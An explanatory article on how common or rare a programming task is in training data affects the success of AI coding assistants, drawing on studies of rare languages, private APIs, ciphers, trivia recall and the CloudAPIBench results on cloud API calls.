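# How the frequency of a task in training data affects AI coding assistants and the tests that measure them

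## What makes a programming request common or rare

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software when a user asks in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and then produces new text piece by piece. Use of these assistants has grown fast. On GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep and share their code, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

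An AI coding assistant may turn one vague sentence into a working web page, but need pages of instructions for a job that a human programmer would consider no harder. One suspected cause is frequency, since the model's training data contains a lot of code like the web page's and very little like the other job's. Frequency can't be the only cause, because some jobs are hard for anyone and some requests leave out facts that nobody could guess. Judging how much frequency explains first requires knowing where the model's training code comes from.

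### How a model learns to write code

Developers train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large collection of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The best-documented collection of code for pretraining is The Stack, which the research collaboration BigCode first assembled from public GitHub repositories (a repository is one project's files and their history). Its first version covered 358 programming languages and its second more than 600, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The second version began as 67.5 terabytes of raw data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the developers cleaned, filtered and sampled this data, added some other code-related data, and ended with a training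 set of about 3 terabytes, or over 900 billion tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, and then on tasks that a computer can grade. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the usual method for code. The model writes a program, the program runs in a sealed-off environment against unit tests (small checks that a piece of code does what it should), and the pass or fail result is used to adjust the model.

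Developers choose what goes into this second stage, so a model can have trained on many examples of a kind of task by the time it is released, even if that kind of task was rare in pretraining. For example, a team with a working compiler and a supply of tests can generate thousands of practice problems in a language that hardly appears on the public web.

### One-shot answers, agents and pass rates

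A one-shot answer is code that the model writes in a single reply, without running it. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the mistake stays in. An agent is a model that can edit files, run code, read the results and try again, so it has a chance to find and fix that mistake. The harness is the software that gives the model these tools and controls how it works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

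Whether a model answers in one shot or works as an agent matters especially for rare tasks. A one-shot answer can draw only on training and the request, but an agent with a manual, some example files and a compiler can get some of the information its training lacked.

Testers usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes all the tests. Models give different answers on different runs, so careful testers repeat each task and can then count successes in several ways. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested agents on 202 tasks from real projects in 13 languages that earlier tests of this kind had mostly neglected. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 81.5% of its attempts. It solved 89.1% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 73.8% all three times. A pass rate reported without further explanation normally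 means the share of attempts that succeeded, which here is 81.5%.

### The units of rarity

How common a task is depends on how often requests like it appear in the data a model learned from. Researchers express much the same idea by calling a task in-distribution or out-of-distribution, though the difference is a matter of degree. Any judgment of how common a task is also depends on which similarities between requests are counted.

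Two invented requests serve as examples. The first is "Make me a to-do list web app." The second comes from an employee of a company that describes its servers in its own configuration language, which nobody outside the company uses: "Write a plug-in for our configuration language that rejects any file in which two services claim the same network port." The company writes its plug-ins in Python.

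The most obvious factor is the programming language, since some languages have far more training data than others. *StarCoder* (2023), which documents an open model trained on The Stack, lists 60.4 gigabytes of Python after filtering, 4.69 of Scala, 0.03 of Racket and 0.01 of Prolog. That is roughly two thousand times as much Python as Racket. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) notes that StarCoder's developers kept only 86 of The Stack's 358 languages, those with more than 500 megabytes of data or a place in the top 50 of a popularity index, so their selection made the rarest languages even rarer. A language with little public code and documentation is called a low-resource language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) goes further and studies Gleam and MoonBit as "no-resource" languages, though it allows that future models may well train on them.

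How common a request is also depends on the library it involves, a package of ready-made code, and on the library's API, the set of functions and settings through which other programs use it. Even a famous program has some settings that people rarely use. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey whose lead author is Alex Gu of MIT, cites an evaluation of Ciri, a tool that uses language models to check configuration files for widely used software such as the database PostgreSQL. The models leaned towards the more popular settings. Private libraries are the extreme case. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) observes that they are often missing from pretraining data and that public code seldom shows how to use them, and *Learning from Execution* (2026) says that performance "drops sharply" in companies that rely on them. The port-checking plug-in is an example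 of this kind of request, because its Python is ordinary but it has to call functions that no public repository contains.

How common a request is also depends on the kind of program. People learning web programming write to-do list apps as an exercise, and public code includes many finished ones. A script that controls one laboratory's home-made instrument may use the same language and popular libraries, but few programs do that job. Gu explained in an interview with Brodsky for *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that such tasks depend more on extrapolating to unseen data and domains. The article lists scientific computing, legacy systems and internal tools as areas where coding agents tend to be less effective.

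Requirements can also be common individually but rare in combination. Suppose one web project in a hundred works offline, one in a hundred supports both Arabic and English, and one in a hundred merges edits that two people make at once. If these features were independent, only one project in a million would have all three. Real features aren't independent, so the true figure could be very different, but the multiplication shows how quickly a request for a to-do list app can become rare as the user adds features. A rare combination isn't necessarily hard to build, because features that don't interact can be built separately.

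The last category is the private conventions of a single codebase, such as how a firm names things, which of its three date functions is approved, and what every new file must contain. Gu and colleagues' survey mentions the style guides of Google and the trading firm Jane Street, but notes that many conventions are visible only in the existing code. "Every company's code base is kind of different and unique," Gu says in MIT's *Can AI really code?*, which describes the result as AI-written code that looks plausible but calls functions that don't exist.

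A request can be common in one of these units and rare in another. A to-do list in Gleam is a very common kind of program in a very rare language. The plug-in is close to the reverse. Python is very common, and looking for duplicates in a list is a beginner's exercise, but only people inside the company know the API, the file format and the house rules. An assistant asked for "a to-do list" can choose defaults for whatever the user left out, and most users will be content. It can't safely do this for the plug-in, because a typical guess about a private file format is probably wrong.

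Rare tasks matter mainly because they may form a long tail, meaning many kinds of task that are each rare but together make up a large share of all work. GitHub's figures for 2025 provide some indirect support for this. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that 63% of repositories were public but 81.5% of contributions went into private ones, so outsiders can't see most of the programming on the site. The figures don't show how much of that hidden work is unusual, and plenty of private repositories must contain ordinary web apps.

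### Rarity and difficulty

A task's difficulty is better defined separately from its rarity, as how much a competent programmer who already knows the language and the tools would still have to work out. The two properties then vary independently, as these four tasks illustrate.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | A function in Python that sorts a list | The same function in Brainfuck, a joke language with eight one-character commands |
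| **Hard** | A compiler for the language C | A scheduler, written in a firm's internal language, that shares out jobs among thousands of machines |

Sorting in Gleam would be a better example than the Brainfuck entry, because Brainfuck is tedious for people too. A C compiler takes an expert a long time to write, but textbooks explain how to build one and the source code of several complete compilers is public. If an assistant did well across the left column and badly across the right, the likely cause would be frequency; if it did well across the top row and badly across the bottom, the likely cause would be difficulty. In practice, researchers rarely have tasks that fit all four cells, and it is tempting to compare sorting in Python with the internal scheduler. Those tasks differ in both frequency and difficulty, so the comparison can't show which one affected the result.

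Microsoft's experience with domain-specific languages, which are built for one narrow purpose, helps to separate the two. *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) reports that accuracy on such languages often starts below 20% and can reach 85% once developers supply good examples and explicit rules. Supplying the rules doesn't simplify the underlying job, so a gain of that size suggests that much of the trouble was missing knowledge. The two figures are the ends of a range, not averages, and the typical gain may be much smaller. Missing knowledge is also the simplest explanation of why the configuration plug-in needs long instructions, since the employee has to write down what the model would otherwise have learned from its training data.

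*Longtail-SWE* shows that the obscurity of a programming language is not a reliable measure of how hard a given task will be. Averaged over the nine model set-ups that Dobrovolskii and colleagues tested, the pass rate was 73.5% in Erlang and 72.8% in Haskell, but only about 58% in Kotlin and 55% in Swift. Kotlin and Swift are the main languages for Android and iPhone apps and are hardly more obscure than Erlang. These results don't show that Erlang is easy, because each language had only 12 to 27 tasks, and the selection dropped most of the tasks that a smaller model had solved in all three attempts, which will have left fewer easy tasks in every language. Dobrovolskii and colleagues attribute the gaps to the particular tasks and agents, not to the languages.

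### Why outsiders can only estimate frequency

Nobody outside the developers of the leading models can search the training data for material similar to a request, which would be the direct way to find out how rare the request is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated). For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists training data and methods as undisclosed.

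The EU's AI Act has led to slightly more disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the quality of these summaries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include GitHub, a public archive of web pages, private datasets from third parties, coding sessions that users agreed to share, employees' use of internal models, synthetic data, and prompts from reinforcement learning. Readers can't tell from the summary how much of this is Racket code or to-do list apps. Other companies are no more forthcoming. By August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*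 (2026) had found that no provider named the specific websites it crawled.

Because researchers cannot see the training set, they estimate how common a task is from frequency proxies, which are public counts such as the number of repositories in a language or the number of calls to a function in The Stack. These proxies undercount data that model developers bought, generated or added in post-training, so a model may have trained extensively on a task that looks rare. They can also overcount, because developers discard much of the public data, as the filtering of The Stack v2 shows.

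Counting rules also affect how common a task appears. *GitHub Language Trends*, a public index that ranks languages by activity, excludes bots, very busy accounts and any repository with fewer than ten recorded events in a month. Its maintainer says the last rule "trims the long tail of one-off repositories". That is sensible for a popularity chart, but many rare tasks would be in those repositories.

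The code being counted also changes over time. Monthly commits (saved changes) on GitHub rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, an increase that Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* attributes to code written by AI. A count from late 2026 therefore partly measures what assistants already produce, and it may be a poor guide to the data an earlier model learned from. Proxies are probably safe for very large gaps, such as the one between Python and Racket in pretraining data, but they are much less reliable for a twofold difference between two libraries.

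## Why frequency should help, in theory

Frequent examples of a task in the training data can help an AI coding assistant in two ways. The model has probably learned how to do the task. And if a request leaves choices open, a model that has learned from many similar programs is more likely to choose what the user had in mind.

The two problems have different remedies. If an assistant makes a to-do list that sorts tasks by date, but the user wanted them sorted by room of the house, one more sentence from the user will fix it. If the user wants the app in Gleam and the model hasn't learned Gleam's syntax, another sentence about the app won't help, and somebody has to supply a manual or train the model further. The company's port-checking plug-in could go wrong in both ways, because the API wasn't in the model's training data and the model can't guess the company's own rules.

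### Learning the skill

If a pattern, such as a call to a particular function, appears in a fraction p of a model's N training examples, it comes up about Np times in training. In a collection of one billion files, a pattern found in one file out of ten thousand appears 100,000 times, and a pattern found in one out of ten million appears 100 times. A pattern with a frequency of one in a billion appears once on average, and about 37% of collections that size would not contain it. If a model needed 100 examples to learn a pattern (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would do poorly on everything rarer than one in ten million. Doubling the collection would lower that threshold only to one in twenty million.

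In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of learning on a threshold of this kind to explain why a model's prediction error falls so regularly as developers add data or parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, each either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently used chunks first because those reduce the error most. They also suppose that use follows a power law, in which the k-th most used skill is needed with probability p_k proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant. If every skill takes τ examples to learn, a training set of D examples is enough to learn the n most used skills, where D·p_n = τ, so n grows in proportion to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

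This implies a very long tail of rarely needed skills. For Pythia, a family of open models trained on public data, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. With that value for α, the thousand most used skills would cover slightly less than half of the times a model needs a skill. A model trained on ten times as much data would learn about eight times as many skills, but its avoidable error would fall by only about 16%, because each new skill is so rarely needed. These estimates come from the theory's formulas, and nobody has counted the skills directly.

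The theory worked well on an artificial problem. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros, some much more frequent than others. The networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency and needed a rough minimum amount of data to learn each one. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where the error on most words fell at several model sizes rather than at one, which suggests that most predictions draw on many skills at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes that skills come in separate chunks, but compares the theory with a rival "Domino" model whose predictions about training time seem closer to published results. The exact formula is therefore unsettled, even if learning by frequency is a good first guess.

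The count Np also leaves out the size of the model and the share of the training data that covers the material to be learned. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of them a model could recall. (This is Xinran Gu of Tsinghua University, not MIT's Alex Gu.) In one run, a very small model of 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies, even though they made up a fifth of its data and each appeared about 3,000 times. For a model of 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the data and about 80% when they made up 40%.

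Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training lowers the total error most by using the available capacity on whatever comes up most often. A fact whose share of the data is too small isn't learned however many times it appears, so p matters in its own right, as well as Np. In the synthetic tests, a model ten times the size could learn facts that were roughly fourteen times rarer. The same jump occurred when the models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so it isn't confined to memorised facts.

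One remedy was to keep only half of the biographies, so that each appeared twice as often in training. This raised the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model from near zero to 37%. Likewise, a developer who wants a model to learn a rare programming language might do better with a modest set of examples, repeated often, than with a huge and varied one. This evidence comes from models far smaller than the commercial assistants, and nobody outside the companies knows where the threshold lies for those assistants.

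### Arithmetic, trivia and ciphers

The best-known evidence about frequency comes from simple tasks outside programming, where researchers can easily count relevant text and check answers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J-6B, an open model with public training text, and counted how often each number occurred in that text. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which the model did much better overall.

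Even the "rare" numbers in this test occurred millions of times, so the gap can't come from a simple lack of exposure. Some of it may reflect difficulty, since small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. But accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are about equally hard for a person to multiply. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the test at many stages of training. Frequency and accuracy were linked only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through. Smaller models mostly failed however common the numbers were. When success doesn't vary with frequency, it can therefore be because the model is too weak for the task or because frequency doesn't matter.

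Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' accuracy on trivia questions changed with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. The count is rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

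Rare questions might also be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues made two further checks. First, they looked at human accuracy and found that people, unlike the models, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the people had the background text in front of them and didn't need to remember anything, which weakens the comparison. Second, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training data, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was substantially less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had been helping.

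In newer models, the main difficulty with rare facts has shifted from storing them to recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

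Letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Across the models designed to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that a model had failed to recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. If code works similarly, a model may have stored an obscure PostgreSQL setting but fail to recall it in a quick answer, and a hint or some reasoning could help. But a model has no stored knowledge of a company's private API to recall. The study tested Wikipedia facts, which are fairly prominent, and page views are only a proxy for how often a fact occurs in training data.

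Trivia tests facts, so it can't show whether frequency also affects procedures. The cleanest early evidence that it does comes from *Embers of Autoregression* by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). Autoregression means predicting each next word from the words before it. The paper's best example is the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Some shifts are more common than others. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though the prompt stated the shift and included an example. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the result.

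GPT-4 also sorted words more accurately when the requested order was more common in web text. It put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, where "ascending" and "descending" are about equally common, its accuracy was 82% and 80%, respectively.

McCoy and colleagues also held the task fixed and varied the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded a message with a shift of 12 as a sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse, when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The researchers claimed only that improbable tasks and answers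 are harder for these models, and said explicitly that they were not claiming models can't handle them.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Most of the accuracy gap GPT-4 had shown between common and rare tasks was gone. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. But the gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort lists in which every word began with "i". Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes did far more reasoning on the rare version. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. An easy test can therefore miss an effect of frequency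 that remains in longer or harder work.

### Guessing what the user wants

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the pull towards probable answers, and the rule also describes what happens when a user leaves choices open. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), or how well the input fits that output multiplied by how common the output is. In a cipher only one answer fits, so the second term should not matter, and its influence causes errors. A vague request for a program fits thousands of programs about equally well, so the second term decides among them. The model then tends to produce a common kind of program, which is usually what a user asking for a to-do list wants.

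The information a request leaves out can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so three bits can single out one possibility in eight. If s is the request, A is the set of programs the user would accept, and P(A|s) is the probability that the model's answer is one of them, the user must supply at least about −log2 P(A|s) more bits.

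If the user adds a detail e and the model takes perfect account of it, the chance of an acceptable program can rise to at most P(A|s)/P(e|s). Here P(A|s) is the chance of an acceptable program before the detail was added, and P(e|s) is the chance that the model's program would have had that detail anyway. Success can be certain only if the detail was at least as improbable as an acceptable program, so a user can't get an unlikely program by adding requirements that the model would have met anyway.

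Suppose a program involves 20 independent design choices and the user cares about all of them. If the model's default matches the user's wish with probability q on each choice, the chance of matching all 20 is q^20.

| Chance that a default matches | All 20 match | Bits missing | All match after the user settles 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 0.3 | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 3 | 35% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 10 | 3% |
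| 50% | About 1 in a million | 20 | 0.1% |

When each default is right 90% of the time, the whole program is still wrong seven times out of eight, but the user has to add only 3 bits of information. At 50%, the defaults don't help and the user must supply all 20 bits. A common task is likely to be near the top of the table because many earlier programs show what people usually choose. For a rare task, the model may have little to go on except habits from more common work, possibly including a preference for Python and popular libraries.

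Users can also want unusual things from a common task. Suppose the task involves 20 choices with two options each, and the model takes the popular option nine times out of ten. If a user wants the popular option every time, the model is missing 3 bits of information about what they want. If they want the unpopular option on two of the choices, it is missing 9.4 bits, because each unpopular choice accounts for 3.3 bits.

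If the choices are not independent, the chance that all 20 defaults match could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, even if each has a 90% chance of matching. It depends on whether the mismatches fall in the same programs or are spread around. Real choices tend to be related. The words "for a hospital" may settle the rules on privacy, passwords and record-keeping together, so a user can often supply several bits at once. Choices can also interfere with each other. Offline use and simultaneous editing are each reasonable, but a program with both needs a rule for when two people change the same item while one of them is offline.

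Bits don't measure the user's effort either. "Use Gleam" is only two words but rules out nearly every program the model would otherwise have written, whereas an exact description of a private file format may take pages. Users also don't always know which choices they have left open until they see the wrong result. The calculation holds only if the model can write any program once it knows which one to write, and that may not be true when the skill itself is rare. A rare task can also leave almost nothing to guess, such as a request to sort a list of numbers in Brainfuck, a very rare language.

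### Where frequency may matter less

Programming has general rules, and a model that has learned a rule can apply it to cases that weren't in its training data. If models learned only from close matches, hardly any new program they wrote would work. Someone who understands loops doesn't need a separate lesson for each list. A program that nobody has written before may also consist entirely of familiar parts.

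In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested whether three early models preferred "the zombie walks" to "the zombie walk", and made similar comparisons for hundreds of nouns in ten kinds of sentence. A noun's frequency in the training text explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance. On the whole, the models did no worse on nouns that occurred about 100 times than on nouns that occurred a million times. They apparently needed few examples of a noun because the rule for singular and plural was the same for every noun.

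A model that has learned a rule can still fail to apply it when an alternative was more common in training. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) describes training several copies of the language model BERT while controlling how often verbs appeared. BERT's behaviour was consistent with a model that generally applies the rule for subject-verb agreement but has difficulty when training has made it strongly expect a different verb form. This suggests that a coding assistant might have less trouble with a rare function that has a distinctive name than with one that closely resembles a popular function but takes its arguments in a different order.

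Other information follows no rule. Following earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts from the share that occur exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the proportion of things seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen. If a large share of the facts in some area appear only once, many others probably never appear, and a model that always answers will get some of those wrong.

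Programs contain both kinds of fact. In the port-checking plug-in, the search for duplicate ports follows general rules, but the name of the function that rejects a file is arbitrary. Frequency should matter much more for the name than for the search. This is one reason to count API calls separately, as a test called CloudAPIBench does for cloud services.

Even when accuracy clearly rises with frequency, the model may have memorised more of the relevant material, or it may have learned a more general rule from the additional examples. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, note that either could explain their own results, in which performance rose with the amount of relevant training text for translation, trivia, general knowledge and school mathematics. To separate the explanations, they measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed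 the frequencies of related phrases in the training data. The match was closest for trivia and insignificant for translation. As models grew, only trivia became more dependent on memorisation, while larger models produced more novel text in translation and reasoning.

This supports the idea that rules and facts depend on frequency in different ways, but the evidence on reasoning is thin. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, so Wang and colleagues had to judge them by how closely their working resembled the correct solution. The distinction still matters for rare tasks, because a model that has memorised popular programs will fail as soon as a request departs from them, while one that learned general rules from those programs may do well on a task that was not in its training data.

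### Three predictions

If frequency helps a model learn the skill, success should rise with frequency among equally difficult tasks. The gap between common and rare tasks should be wide for arbitrary details such as function names and narrow where a general rule gives the answer. Reasoning should also narrow the gap, as should post-training on the rare kind of task. A good test could follow the comparison between cipher shifts of 2 and 3. The prediction would be weakened if success stayed flat across a wide range of frequencies, as it did for the nouns, while the model was neither failing everything nor passing everything.

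If the model also relies on frequency to guess what the user wants, it should pick the common option when the request leaves the choice open. Evidence that assistants often pick popular tools wouldn't confirm this, because a popular tool is often a sensible choice. A better test is a request in which other details make an unpopular tool the better choice. An assistant that uses those details would switch, so one that still picks the popular tool is relying on frequency.

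Finally, extra specification should help rare tasks more, since the user has more to supply. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gives some early support for this from shift ciphers. Its method generates more explicit instructions for a task, and these improved results more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o got worse.

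For programs, this prediction depends on how the tester measures success. In the table above, settling half of the choices raises the chance of a fully correct program from 12% to 35% for the common task, where defaults match 90% of the time, but only from about one in a million to one in a thousand for the rare task, where they match half the time. The rare task gains more in the share of choices that come out right, which rises from 50% to 75%, compared with 90% to 95% for the common task. A test that records only whether the whole program passes could therefore miss the benefit of a longer specification on rare tasks, unless the specification is nearly complete.

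## Counting how often an API appears in public code

Cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure offer programmers many functions. Calls to these functions look much alike, but some appear in public code very often and others almost never, which makes them good for looking for an effect of frequency. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, used this contrast to build CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that each need one AWS or Azure call.

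### How CloudAPIBench works

Each task is an unfinished program that loads the right library, sets up the variables, includes a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is AWS's permissions system), and stops just before the API call. The researchers wrote new tasks for the test, so models couldn't have memorised the answers from existing programs.

The frequency counts come from files in The Stack v2 that relate to AWS or Azure. Each count includes every definition or call of a function with the API's name. An API with 0–10 occurrences was classed as rare, one with 11–100 as medium, and one with 101 or more as common. The published percentages imply that 267 tasks used rare APIs, 150 used medium ones and 205 used common ones.

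Jain and colleagues tested each API call on a stub instead of the real cloud service. A stub is an empty function that takes the same arguments as the real one. A program picks out the first call in the model's answer and tries it on the stub. The call fails if it names the wrong function, leaves out a required argument or includes an argument that doesn't exist. Otherwise it counts as valid. For example, if a function for deleting a message requires the queue's address and the message's number, a call with only the address fails. A call with both passes even if the address is wrong, so a valid call won't always work in practice.

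The table shows the share of valid calls for three of the twelve models, beside their scores on HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval | Common APIs | Medium APIs | Rare APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.44% | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.45% | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| GPT-4o | 90.20% | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

GPT-4o scored 55 points lower on rare APIs than on common ones, a gap far too large to be chance with this many tasks. HumanEval scores also predicted these results poorly. StarCoder2-3B came within 10 points of GPT-4o on common APIs despite solving less than a third of the HumanEval problems. GPT-4o was less than 4 points ahead of DeepSeekCoder-33B on rare APIs, although their HumanEval scores were 38 points apart.

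Among GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare APIs, 53% named a function that doesn't exist, 34% named the right function but had the wrong arguments, and 13% named a real function that did something else. The invented names were often reasonable guesses. For example, given a comment about getting the latest upgrade details for a deployment, Google's CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. This fits the prediction that frequency matters most for arbitrary details such as function names.

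### Putting the documentation in the prompt

If the model fails because it doesn't know the API, telling it about the API should help. Jain and colleagues tested this with StarCoder2-3B by adding different parts of the correct API's documentation to the prompt. Their "API specification" is just the function's name and its required and optional arguments.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls, all tasks |
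|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and arguments (API specification) | 53 | 86.82% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

Adding about 50 tokens of the right information more than doubled the share of valid calls. The description hardly helped, probably because the comment in the task already explained what the call should do, but not how to write it.

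This is close to a direct test of the claim that rare tasks need more specification, because only the information in the prompt changed, while the model, tasks and scoring stayed the same. The 86.82% covers all the tasks, but it can be used to work out a minimum gain on rare APIs. Common APIs started at 84.39%, so they could gain at most 16 points. Even if every common and medium call had been valid, the model would have needed valid calls on 69% of the rare tasks to reach the overall figure, so success on rare APIs rose by at least 57 points. The test favours this remedy because the scoring checks only names and arguments, which are exactly what the API specification lists, and a working program needs more than those.

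In practice, software has to search for the right page of documentation and may find the wrong one. The researchers had the model draft a call, used a keyword search to find documentation of similar calls, and had the model try again with the result in its prompt. They controlled how often the search returned the right page. When it was right half the time, StarCoder2-3B improved from 11.61% to 46.07% on rare APIs but fell from 84.39% to 67.32% on common ones. GPT-4o fell further on common APIs, from 93.66% to 54.63%. For StarCoder2-3B, the search stopped lowering results on common APIs only when it was right more than 80% of the time. The model could already write most of those calls correctly without documentation, and an irrelevant page led it away from the right answer.

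To avoid unnecessary searches, Jain and colleagues had the software search only if the first draft named a function that doesn't exist or the model had given a low probability to any part of the name. With GPT-4o, this triggered a search on 3% of the common tasks and 51% of the rare ones. The model made valid calls on 94.15% of common APIs and 55.43% of rare ones, cutting the gap from 55 percentage points to 39. The search was still wrong half the time, so a better one might have narrowed the gap further.

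### Counting in the data used for training

CloudAPIBench's counts come from a public collection that may differ from GPT-4o's training data. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by counting in the datasets that they or earlier researchers had used to fine-tune the models, that is, to train them further for one particular job. The jobs were suggesting which Java APIs a program should call next, revising code after a reviewer's comment, and identifying the type of security flaw that a change repairs. The models were CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are small and old, and three tools specialised for these jobs.

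The datasets had very long tails. The Java data contained 99,317 different APIs, but the 213 most frequent made up half of the uses. Zhou and colleagues divided each set of test examples into a "head", the half with the more frequent answers, and a "tail", the half with the less frequent ones. An example in the tail isn't necessarily unusual, because the tail contains half of the examples.

Models scored 30.0% to 254.0% higher on the head than on the tail. This appears in the paper's summary as "between 30.0% and 254.0% worse" on the tail, which can't be right because no score can be more than 100% worse. The 30% comes from MulaRec, a tool that suggests APIs, which gave exactly the right answer for 52.0% of the head and 40.0% of the tail. The 254% comes from CodeBERT's revisions of code, where the scores were 17.7% and 5.0%. The two gaps are almost the same in percentage points, at 12.0 and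 12.7.

Some of the difference on these two jobs may be due to difficulty. An answer could contain several APIs or edits, and its rarity was the sum of a score for each one. Longer answers therefore tended to fall in the tail, and they are also harder to get exactly right. The security job doesn't have this problem, because each example has a single answer, and CodeBERT still scored 82.8% on the head and 59.4% on the tail. Its accuracy on that job was high for the most frequent 40% of examples and much lower for the rest, rather than falling steadily with frequency.

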